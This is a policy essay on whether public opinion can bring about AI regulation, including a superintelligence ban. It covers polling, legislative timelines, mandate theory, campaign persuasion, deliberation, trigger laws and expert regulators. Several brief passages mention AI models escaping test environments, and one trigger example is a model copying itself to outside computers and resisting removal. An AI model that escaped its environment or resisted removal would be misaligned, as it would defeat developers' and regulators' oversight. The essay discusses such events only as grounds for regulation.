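People can oppose data centres without wanting to stop AI. In a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), nearly 55% of Trump's core supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules, and 27% preferred a pause. Yet only 29% of the same group would support a data centre within ten miles of home, so many of them apparently want the technology but not a data centre nearby.

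Party advantage also differs between data centres and AI itself. In a Hart Research poll for the advocacy group Climate Power, Democrats led by 21 points on data centres among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). A month earlier, Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI.

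Tech Oversight arrived at its count of 136 races by searching for phrases such as "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online". It found some candidates warning of AI's dangers, but most of the advertisements it counted were about household bills, corruption and children. The midterms therefore tested whether voters would punish politicians over a nearby data center that may raise their bills, and no comparable contest has tested whether they would do so over superintelligence.

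### How far policy follows the average citizen

Even an issue that decides votes may not produce a law. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the best-known study of the link between public opinion and policy, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed change in US policy. They checked whether the government made each change within four years, then estimated the separate influence of average citizens, people at the 90th percentile of income, and organised interest groups.

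Average citizens' support had a near-zero effect after controlling for the other two groups, which both had substantial effects. Policy also tended to stay as it was. When 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

The first finding depends on separating the influence of two groups that usually agree. Across the questions, the correlation between average and affluent citizens' support was 0.78, where 1 would mean the two always rose and fell together. If both groups support safety testing and Congress requires it, researchers cannot tell from the law alone whose support mattered, so the estimate depends heavily on cases in which the groups differ.

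Peter Enns (2015), in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, argued that the average citizen would often get the same result even if officials listened only to the affluent. The two groups may support a proposal at different levels but still rank proposals similarly, so average citizens would be represented by coincidence. They could lose that representation if the rankings diverged, but as long as the rankings are similar, evidence that policy follows the views of the affluent does not show that government routinely ignores what most people want.

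Omar Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, showed that the statistical test tends to underestimate average citizens' influence by a wide margin. In the same data, when average and affluent citizens disagreed, the two groups got their way about equally often.

Neither reply removes the bias toward leaving policy alone, which is the more important finding for superintelligence. If the 43% applied to AI, an 80% majority for safety testing would have a slightly worse than even chance of getting it within four years. A ban would probably have a lower chance, because fewer people support it when they can choose standards instead, and companies would oppose it more strongly. But the same bias helps the public block laws, such as the proposed moratorium on state AI laws.

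Interest groups are also less united on AI than business was on many of the issues in the study. Anthropic funds a campaign for safeguards, while investors in OpenAI fund one against most of them. Legislators can therefore find allies and money on either side, which may give public opinion more influence. But both camps include companies building more powerful systems, and neither is funding a campaign for a ban.

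### When a law uses up the demand for more

Public demand can also fade because the government responds to it. In *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), Christopher Wlezien compared US spending with answers to questions about whether the government was spending too much, too little or about the right amount. When spending on defence rose, for example, fewer people then wanted it to rise further. Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat, which calls for heat only until the room is warm enough. In symbols,

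*R* = *P*\* − *P*

where *P*\* is the amount of policy people want, *P* is the amount they have, and *R* is their demand for more.

The strictness of AI policy can be put on a scale from 0 (no regulation) to 10 (a ban on superintelligence). If the public wants 7 and current policy, *P*, is 2, demand for stricter policy is 5. A law requiring safety standards then raises *P* to 5, and demand falls to 2. If campaigners meanwhile persuade people to want 8, demand is 3, which is still lower than before the law. Support for a further step could therefore fall even though people had become more worried.

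Poll questions about whether there should be "more regulation" of AI measure *R*, the gap between the rules people want and the rules they think exist. An increase can therefore mean that people want stricter rules or that they think existing rules have become weaker. The six-point rise Navigator found in the share of people who want more regulation could reflect either.

Wlezien studied spending, where people can see at least roughly what the government is doing. Few voters could say how strict an AI law is. A weak law with a reassuring name might satisfy them, or they might not notice a strong one. Campaigners for a ban are most at risk of losing public demand after an early, well-publicised law about something else, such as chatbots for children. A law that cancelled state protections could instead increase demand.

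### Sudden harms and fast laws

Laws sometimes pass very quickly after a shock, which political scientists call a focusing event. Thomas Birkland, who studied earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, used the term for a sudden, fairly rare and harmful event that the public and officials learn about at almost the same time. Such an event moves an issue up the agenda without slow persuasion.

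A 1962 US drug law is the closest parallel to what many AI campaigners want. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959 and introduced a bill in 1961, which opponents weakened. In July 1962, Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe, and that one sceptical official had kept it off the US market. Congress passed a strengthened bill, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October, less than three months after the story broke. Since then, manufacturers have had to prove that new drugs work.

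A bill was ready, the remedy was easy to connect to the harm, and the worst damage had happened abroad. An AI accident in another country could in principle have a similar effect.

Strong public demand after a shock does not guarantee a law. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, around nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers. Four months later, a proposal to extend them won 54 votes in the US Senate, six fewer than it needed to advance. Less than four weeks after the Christchurch mosque shootings of March 2019, New Zealand's Parliament voted 119 to 1 to ban most semi-automatic weapons. New Zealand has a single legislative chamber, and its government and main opposition party agreed on the ban. Institutions and organised opposition mattered more than the size of the majority among the public.

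AI incidents may be poor focusing events because so much about them is open to dispute. A plane crash is undeniable, but when a model escapes a test environment, a company can describe it as a software fault, a misuse of the product or a successful safety test. Campaigners can prepare for an incident by drafting a bill and finding sponsors, but they cannot choose when it happens or what kind of harm it causes. A cyberattack, for example, might lead to a cybersecurity law that does not restrict the development of superintelligence.

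### Five years from proposal to enforcement

The European Union's AI Act shows how long an ambitious law can take without a shock. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published a discussion paper on AI and proposed the Act over a year later, in April 2021. The Act then had to pass the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament.

| Stage | Completed | Months taken | What public pressure could do |
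|---|---|---|---|
| Member states agree their position | December 2022 | 20 | Make governments treat the law as urgent |
| Parliament agrees its position | June 2023 | 6 | Speed up a vote |
| Council and Parliament strike a deal | December 2023 | 6 | Make it costly to block a deal |
| Final votes, legal checks, entry into force | August 2024 | 8 | Little |
| Duties begin for makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | 12 | Win a shorter notice period |
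| Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 12 | Win earlier enforcement, if the regulator has staff |

AI changed while legislators were working on the law. The original proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released 19 months later, so legislators had to add them. In November 2023, with a deal close, France, Germany and Italy argued that companies should regulate such models themselves. The EU later postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027 at the earliest.

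AI changed a great deal in that time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, measured progress by the length of software tasks that AI systems could complete half the time, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. Between 2019 and early 2025 it doubled about every seven months. The Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force, so on that trend the length of task would have doubled 5.6 times, an increase of nearly fifty-fold:

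number of doublings = months of delay / doubling time in months

The doubling time appeared closer to four months for the most recent models in their data. The next table includes that rate and one twice as fast to show how much the pace matters.

| Interval | Months | Doublings, if one takes 7 months | 4 months | 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide story to US drug law | 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
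| Wilmington, Ohio: council approves land for data centres, voters overturn it | 9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| California: first bill on advanced AI to a law in force | 23 | 3.3 | 5.8 | 11.5 |
| AI Act: proposal to entry into force | 39 | 5.6 | 9.8 | 19.5 |
| Period in which Gilens and Page looked for a policy change | 48 | 6.9 | 12 | 24 |
| AI Act: proposal to enforcement for general-purpose models | 63 | 9 | 15.8 | 31.5 |

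Task length is measured mainly on software tasks, and nobody knows what length would correspond to superintelligence, so the table can't show whether a law would arrive too late. It does show how outdated a law's description of AI could become. A rule that names particular abilities will go out of date sooner than one that lets a regulator update its tests.

### Where pressure saves time

Wilmington's voters reversed a city council decision within nine months because they didn't need anyone else's agreement. The council rezoned about 546 acres for data centres in February, residents collected enough signatures to force a vote, and about 80% voted to reverse the decision in November. The United States has no national referendum, but about half the states let citizens put a proposed law on the ballot, including California, where several leading AI companies are based. A state ballot measure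 on advanced AI could bypass a reluctant legislature, but it could still be challenged in court or be overridden by federal law.

California's ordinary legislative process was faster than the EU's. A state senator introduced a bill on advanced AI in February 2024, the legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September despite public support. He signed a narrower bill a year later, after its sponsor had dropped some of the provisions that companies most disliked. Compromise may therefore save more time than additional public support, though the resulting law is weaker.

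The presidency is the largest obstacle in Washington. Trump has resisted slowing AI development because of competition with China, the Associated Press reported, although 67% of Americans disapprove of his handling of AI. Democrats will control the Congress that meets in January 2027, but most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Unless Trump changes his mind or many Republicans break with him, a law he opposes would have to wait until his term ends in January 2029. That is more than two years away, or 3.5 to 13 doublings at the rates in the table.

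Public pressure works best on delays that politicians choose, such as when leaders won't schedule a vote, a party holds out for a concession, or a president won't sign a bill. The vote by 99 senators to remove the moratorium on state AI laws shows that a party can abandon its leaders' position within weeks. Pressure does much less to speed up technical work. A new regulator has to hire people who can test advanced models, and it competes for them with the companies it regulates. Legislators can start some of this work early, for instance by paying for testing staff before they agree on what to forbid.

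Data centres will probably receive attention first. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who won governorships in three states with many data centres had hard-line positions on them in their platforms. Restrictions there could slow AI somewhat by making computing power scarcer, but developers can build elsewhere, and a zoning rule doesn't limit what they do with the computers they already have.

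### Binding rules in December 2026

Several binding laws now cover the most advanced AI models, mostly through duties to test, disclose and report:

- **European Union.** The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
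- **California.** Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state. They must also send it summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.
- **New York.** The RAISE Act, which Bores co-wrote, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and to report serious incidents within 72 hours.
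- **South Korea.** A general AI law took effect in January 2026 and includes risk-management duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing power.

None of these laws bans building a superintelligence. California and New York do not require a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model, and their maximum fines are small for companies that raise billions of dollars.

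Congress has passed no law that sets comparable duties. Toscano and Stone report that after Republican leaders twice failed to block state regulation, Trump signed an order asking officials to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework, and Senator Marsha Blackburn released a large proposal of her own. A Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 goes further than the state laws. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to submit them to a federal testing programme before deployment or pay at least $1 million a day. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

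## Whether easily shifted opinion can authorise action

A mandate is the public's authorisation for government to take a particular course of action. A ban on superintelligence would need a strong one, because it would stop companies from doing something that is now legal, and because most voters cannot judge for themselves the harm it is meant to prevent. Some political theorists think that easily moved opinion cannot supply a mandate, however large the majority.

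### The case against a mandate

The sceptical argument has four steps:

1. A majority authorises a policy only if it expresses the citizens' own judgement.
2. If a different paragraph would have reversed someone's answer, the answer reflects whoever spoke last.
3. Many answers about advanced AI are of this kind.
4. A majority made up of such answers therefore authorises nothing.

The journalist Walter Lippmann argued in *Public Opinion* (1922) that people respond to "pictures in our heads" of a world too large to observe, which gives great power to anyone who supplies the pictures. His argument applies well to superintelligence, which nobody has ever observed. In *The Phantom Public* (1925), he concluded that voters cannot direct policy and should mostly limit themselves to supporting or removing those who do.

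The economist Joseph Schumpeter went further in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), arguing that politicians and interest groups manufacture the popular will much as advertisers create demand for a product. He therefore saw the popular will as a result of politics, not its source. He defined democracy as a method by which leaders compete for votes, with the winners entitled to govern. On this view, a government elected because of electricity prices could legitimately ban superintelligence, but it could not claim a popular mandate for the ban.

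In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue that most voters choose according to group loyalty and recent conditions, and often take their policy views from their party. They claim that shark attacks off New Jersey in 1916 reduced President Wilson's vote in beach towns, though he had no control over the attacks. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall later reanalysed the evidence and doubted that the effect was real. If voters do behave like this, a surge of support for an AI law after a frightening incident may reflect only fear.

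### The case for one

Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro gave the standard reply in *The Rational Public* (1992). They collected more than a thousand policy questions that American pollsters had repeated in identical words over about fifty years. On more than half of them, national opinion did not change significantly. When it did, it usually moved in a sensible direction given events and new information.

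Averaging answers across millions of people largely cancels out random changes, which addresses Converse's worry that people answer at random. It does not cancel out influence that shifts many people's answers in the same direction, so it does not address Schumpeter's worry that somebody has manufactured those answers.

Page and Shapiro thought the public responds sensibly to the information it receives, and they recognised that false information can therefore mislead it. Their examples include the Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964, when American officials reported an attack on US ships that almost certainly never happened.

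Defenders of easily shifted opinion can question whether it is a bad sign that people change their answers. Someone who changes their mind on learning that an AI model has escaped its test environment is using their judgement, and a citizen whom no evidence could move would be a worse source of authority. Sceptics need to show that whoever spoke last would have persuaded people as easily with a bad argument as with a good one.

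In a 2011 article on representation, the political theorist Lisa Disch argues that citizens need not form their preferences before politics begins. In her view, people work out what they want partly in response to leaders and campaigns, so a campaign's influence does not by itself discredit the result. She judges the result by whether people can hear challenges to it and reconsider.

### The public that AI has

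In the experiments on AI danger, warnings changed beliefs fairly reliably but had less effect on support for specific laws. Neither theory predicts this well. If answers followed the last speaker, support for laws should have moved about as much as belief did. A sensible public that came to see a threat as more serious should also have wanted more done about it, but Menon and Zhang's participants did not. Perhaps many people already wanted rules for other reasons, such as distrust of AI companies, and one more reason made little difference.

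Some apparent instability in opinion reflects a fixed ranking of options. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for a temporary ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation but 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards. This would fit a public in which about four in ten voters rank standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. These voters would be authorising standards, and a ban only if standards were unavailable.

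*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, put the sceptics' claim about the last speaker to a harder test. It asked 1,202 US adults to consider a proposal to require tests of AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as those on loans, hiring and medical coverage. They read five arguments for the proposal and five against, alternating between the two sides. Each supporting argument was found convincing by 77% to 84% of respondents, and each opposing argument by 59% to 69%. At least 46% must have found both arguments in the last pair convincing.

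The last argument respondents read, that the law would give federal bureaucrats too much power, was also the most convincing of the five opposing arguments. Immediately afterwards, the survey restated the proposal, and 79% favoured it, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats. Respondents could evidently agree with an opposing argument and still favour the proposal.

The survey did not record people's views before they read the arguments, so it cannot show whether the arguments changed anyone's mind. Its respondents came from panels that people volunteer to join. The proposal was also much milder than a ban on superintelligence. In 2026 the Program for Public Consultation surveyed competitive states and districts. It reported that in nearly all of them, at least two-thirds of respondents in each party supported every AI proposal, including one to regulate large-scale AI programs.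 However, it chose the questions because they had drawn support from both parties before, so the results cannot show how often the parties agree in general.

A sceptic could reply that support for safety rules is steady because it is shallow, since people rarely object to safety in the abstract. This objection has some force, but if easily shifted opinion cannot authorise a ban, it cannot authorise companies to build superintelligence either. Defenders of the companies would answer that nobody in a free society needs the public's permission for lawful work. Whether that holds for work that might endanger everyone is a moral question that evidence about opinion cannot settle.

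### Informing and manipulating

If opinion that has shifted can still authorise action, it matters how people were persuaded. A usable test is whether they would keep their new view after learning the persuader's methods and purpose. This resembles Immanuel Kant's 1795 principle that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if it could succeed only while its purpose stayed secret.

Researchers could run the test as an experiment. They would persuade people, then reveal who wrote the message, what the writer wanted and which relevant facts the writer left out, and ask again a week later:

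retained share = shift after disclosure / shift before disclosure

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot experiment came close to this. When people could see the chatbot's instructions on screen, their attitudes moved half as far as without a label, which suggests a retained share of about one half. But they saw the instructions during the conversation, so they may have resisted from the start rather than reconsidered later.

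The test cannot show whether a view is true, so the facts need a separate check. People may drop an accurate belief because they dislike the person who taught it to them, and may keep a false one even after being corrected.

Message testing can be legitimate, since a teacher also looks for the explanation that works, but it risks becoming manipulation when a firm chooses claims only for their effect. In Engagious's first round of focus groups, the claim that AI makes people dumber did poorly because users did not think it was true of themselves. The firm replaced it with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored better. A listener who learned of the switch could reasonably wonder whether the firm believed either claim. The firm also brought in the story of the escaped OpenAI model. A listener who learned why would probably still care about the story, because the incident is evidence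 whatever the firm's motive for mentioning it. Listeners would also want to know who the firm's client was, but the published summary does not name it.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* is harder to defend. It discusses a teenager's suicide linked to a chatbot, and notes that people may overestimate how common such events are because examples come easily to mind. It then recommends using such stories to raise AI's political importance, "regardless of how common they may be". A parent who learned that a story had been used this way might still want safer chatbots, but would have reason to lower their estimate of the danger. A campaign could avoid this problem by telling people how common the harm is, if that is known.

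Many parents who asked for a chatbot law would probably not mind learning that campaigners hoped it would lead to rules on catastrophic risks, since they would still get the law. But they would not have authorised limits on superintelligence. Leicht observes that political support for AI regulation does not come mainly from arguments about AI safety, so a campaigner who presents all that support as a mandate against superintelligence claims more than people agreed to.

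### Andrew Ng's charge

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, accuses some campaigners of manipulation in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026). He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI". His evidence is a large British study, apparently Social Change Lab's trial, in which messages about extinction did badly and those about warfare and the environment did better. He expects a flood of messages on those two subjects, whatever their merits.

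Ng accepts that AI in warfare, job losses and children's welfare deserve serious attention, but he objects to one-sidedness. He thinks people view data centres' environmental impact far more negatively than the facts justify, and that companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. He asks whether a campaign holds a consistent position or promotes whatever concern sways people at the time.

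That question would identify a group that attacked data centres one month and lost interest in them the next. It works less well for a group that sincerely worries about both jobs and extinction but raises jobs first because people listen to that concern. It could also miss someone who had misled the public consistently for years.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made a similar charge about "propaganda money" from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. Fortune (2025) reports that Sacks cited polling in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many ways besides this foundation's funding, so the comparison is very weak evidence that the money changed American opinion. The foundation replied that leaders across the political spectrum share its view that AI brings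 both benefits and unprecedented risks.

The campaigners reply to Ng that they are helping people act on views they already hold. Social Change Lab's Manifund proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes its aim as effective democratic participation. This reply is convincing for people who already want regulation, but it does not justify exaggerating a harm to make them want it more.

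Some campaigners set themselves rules that would help them pass the test. PauseAI's *Communication strategy* tells supporters to emphasise uncertainty and cite expert surveys, and also to show their emotions. Other groups use methods that need more disclosure. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes an event in Berkeley where people who usually make videos about romance novels, climate change or tech tips got advice on spreading the message that rogue AI could wipe out humankind. Viewers would need to know about any training or payment to judge the videos fairly.

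The same standard applies to those who promote AI. EMJ's *AI Support Jumps when Framed Around NHS Benefits* covers a British report that tested arguments on 2,004 adults. Support for using more AI was 45%, but 56% among people who had heard a short argument about public services. The argument that AI might make people better off had no significant effect. Ng criticises this method, though here it serves a cause he favours. People might well still support using more AI after learning about the test, provided AI does shorten hospital waiting lists. But their approval of AI in hospitals is little evidence of their views on superintelligence.

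Super PAC advertisements that never mentioned AI provide weaker authority for action on it. A voter who chose a candidate because of an advertisement about immigration, then learned that AI investors had paid for it to get lighter regulation, could fairly say that nobody had asked for their view on AI. The same is true when groups that want stronger safeguards pay for the advertisements, so neither side can treat those votes as a mandate.

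Readers of Ng's own essay would also benefit from some disclosure. He runs a fund that starts AI companies, and he supports federal rules that would override state limits on AI development. He writes that oil companies' campaign of fear against nuclear power led to millions of early deaths from air pollution. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, also think regulators went too far on nuclear power, but they put the deaths in the hundreds of thousands and blame regulatory barriers, without mentioning oil companies. Readers persuaded by Ng's comparison with nuclear power should know that both the number of deaths and their cause are open to dispute.

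### Asking an informed sample

Giving people time and balanced information before asking them can produce a more trustworthy answer. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample, provide briefing materials checked by people with different views, and arrange small-group discussions and sessions with competing experts. Then they ask the same questions again. Because everyone hears both sides, the final answers are much less likely to depend on which side people heard last.

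*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) analysed four such polls of Americans on 65 proposals, including one in which 393 people discussed how AI chatbots should behave. On a scale from 0 to 10, deliberation narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points and reduced the standard deviation of people's answers by 0.13. These changes are small, but they are the opposite of the common fear that political discussion polarises people.

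The researchers then had 4,088 people each talk with a chatbot for about ten minutes, most about these proposals and the rest about travel. Average opinions on the proposals tended to move in the same direction as in the deliberative polls, but the gap between the parties did not narrow. Chatbots might therefore be a quick way to inform people, but they do not reproduce what happens when people who disagree talk to each other.

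Deliberation would not necessarily favour campaigners for a ban. *Science and Technology*, from the Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law, summarises a controlled experiment in which people became more supportive of using AI in decision-making after learning about specific uses. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 poll of 503 people in the United States and India on AI agents. Participants were cautious about medical and financial uses but open to them with safeguards such as requiring the user's approval. Meta, Microsoft and other companies helped organise that poll, and its questions were about how to deploy AI agents. A poll on whether anyone should build superintelligence would need organisers without a commercial interest in the answer.

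Small samples are another weakness. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's October 2025 poll on Colorado's AI law had 202 participants from across the country and a control group of 273, according to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. Comparing only the two groups' final answers would give a margin of error of about nine percentage points. For the 52 participants from Colorado and their control group of 67, it would be about 18. Comparing each person's answers before and after deliberating would be more precise.

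A citizens' assembly asks its members to write proposals as well as answer questions. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one in French-speaking Switzerland. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people, 734 answered a survey, and 177 of those were willing to attend. They then drew 40 members, weighting the draw so that the assembly would resemble the population. The volunteers were more educated than the other respondents and less likely to be on the political right, and the weighting only partly corrected this.

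The members met for four days in November 2025, and the report with their 20 proposals appeared in February. They asked for a federal AI office and for limits on AI systems' power to make decisions on their own. Superintelligence was not among the five issues they chose, though 63% of the survey's respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. An assembly free to set its own agenda may never take up the question campaigners most want answered.

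Three or four months is fast enough for advice, but a binding decision takes longer. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly first met in October 2016 and recommended legal abortion the following spring, but voters did not approve it until May 2018, by two to one. France's climate convention of 150 citizens produced 149 proposals. President Macron had promised to pass them on unfiltered, but the government weakened or dropped many of them.

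Members of an assembly can keep to their conclusions when public opinion swings, since they have already heard the main objections. The rest of the country has not, so an advertising campaign could still turn it against the proposals. Bruce Ackerman and James Fishkin proposed a "Deliberation Day", on which the whole American electorate would meet in small groups before an election. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* investigates a cheaper approach, in which an AI-assisted system moderates online groups. If the subject were AI law, outsiders would need to check that the system did not favour the company that supplied its model.

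### Laws that wait for a danger sign

A legislature can also pass a law today that takes effect only if a stated danger sign appears. Winter and Bullock call such rules "if-then commitments". The law has to specify the sign, who decides whether it has appeared, and what happens next. For example, if an independent laboratory found that a model could copy itself to outside computers and resist removal, the model's developer would have to stop training more capable models until the laboratory was satisfied.

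A law that takes effect only if AI is found to be dangerous suits a public whose beliefs about danger shift more than its policy views. Someone who puts the chance of such a finding at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can agree on what should happen if it occurs. The person who expects no danger also expects the law to impose almost no burden. An advertisement could change either person's estimate without changing their view of the law.

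Trigger laws can take effect as soon as their condition is met, even years after they pass. In 2005, South Dakota passed a ban on most abortions that would apply if the Supreme Court allowed it. The ban took effect 17 years later, on the day of the Court's ruling. It had stayed in place through every change in public opinion, which is a strength if the law still reflects what people want but a serious fault if it does not. Requiring legislators to renew a trigger law on AI every few years could reduce that risk, but each renewal would give opponents another chance to end it.

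The hard part is finding a good trigger, particularly for loss of control, which no official statistic measures. Under a US programme dating from 1970, unemployed workers get extra weeks of benefits when their state's insured unemployment rate averages at least 5% over 13 weeks and is at least a fifth higher than in the same period of the previous two years. Official statistics show whether a state has met both conditions. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work* quotes Representative Greg Casar presenting a jobs plan for use if "unemployment rises and AI starts replacing a large number of jobs". A similar trigger could work for that plan, though it would be hard to prove that AI was responsible.

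False alarms could also weaken public support. Suppose one model in a hundred is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. Among 10,000 models, it would flag 90 dangerous ones and 198 safe ones, so more than two-thirds of the alarms would be false. A sensible law would require a short pause and a second test after the first alarm. Such checks need not take long. CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* covers a six-day investigation of an incident by METR, an independent evaluator.

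A trigger can also go out of date. The California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had reportedly spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model underlying its leading system. If a superintelligence gave no clear sign before it became dangerous, a law that depended on a trigger would take effect too late.

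### Standing powers for an expert body

A legislature could instead create an expert body with lasting powers to set definitions, inspect developers and stop dangerous work. The body could then act without waiting for a new law or a new majority. Aviation regulators can act within days. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX on 10 March 2019, China's regulator grounded the aircraft within a day, and the American regulator grounded it within three.

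The same case shows that a regulator with the power to act may not use it. The American regulator had let Boeing do much of its own safety certification, and it allowed the aircraft to keep flying for more than four months after the first crash. An AI regulator would depend even more on the companies for information and expertise. Winter and Bullock therefore want governments to build up knowledge and staff before they need them, through reporting rules, protection for whistleblowers, better pay, and perhaps a reserve of private experts officials could call on in an emergency.

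Winter and Bullock do not want such a body to restrict AI research now, and they answer several objections to giving government more capacity. One is that regulators with strong powers may look for reasons to use them. Another is that unelected officials are less directly accountable to voters than legislators are. A third is that a government could use its powers to punish its enemies, which Winter and Bullock think happened in the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic. A federal judge later struck down the government's designation of the company as a supply chain risk, so courts can provide some protection. Their main safeguard is oversight by elected officials, and they leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals because of the danger of abuse.

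This leaves a gap for anyone worried about superintelligence, since reporting rules and inspectors cannot halt a developer who refuses to stop. American courts would probably also require Congress to explicitly grant any power to halt development. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that agencies need clear authorisation for decisions of great economic and political significance.

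Many voters would accept an expert body, though with reservations. In the Maryland survey, 69% of respondents found the argument about excessive bureaucratic power convincing, yet most still wanted the tests. In a large survey covered in the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*, voters in political battlegrounds favoured a new federal agency for AI.

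An expert body is well protected against a swing in the polls, because its powers last until a legislature removes them. It is less protected against a change of government. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission before their terms ended. A president who opposed limits on AI could dismiss AI regulators too, or appoint people who would not use their powers.

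Combining an expert body with a trigger law would partly answer the objection about unelected officials. Legislators, perhaps advised by a citizens' assembly, would decide in advance what must happen if a danger sign appeared, and the experts would decide only whether one had appeared. Companies would have a strong incentive to influence that decision, so the law would need to let a second laboratory challenge a finding that a model was safe.
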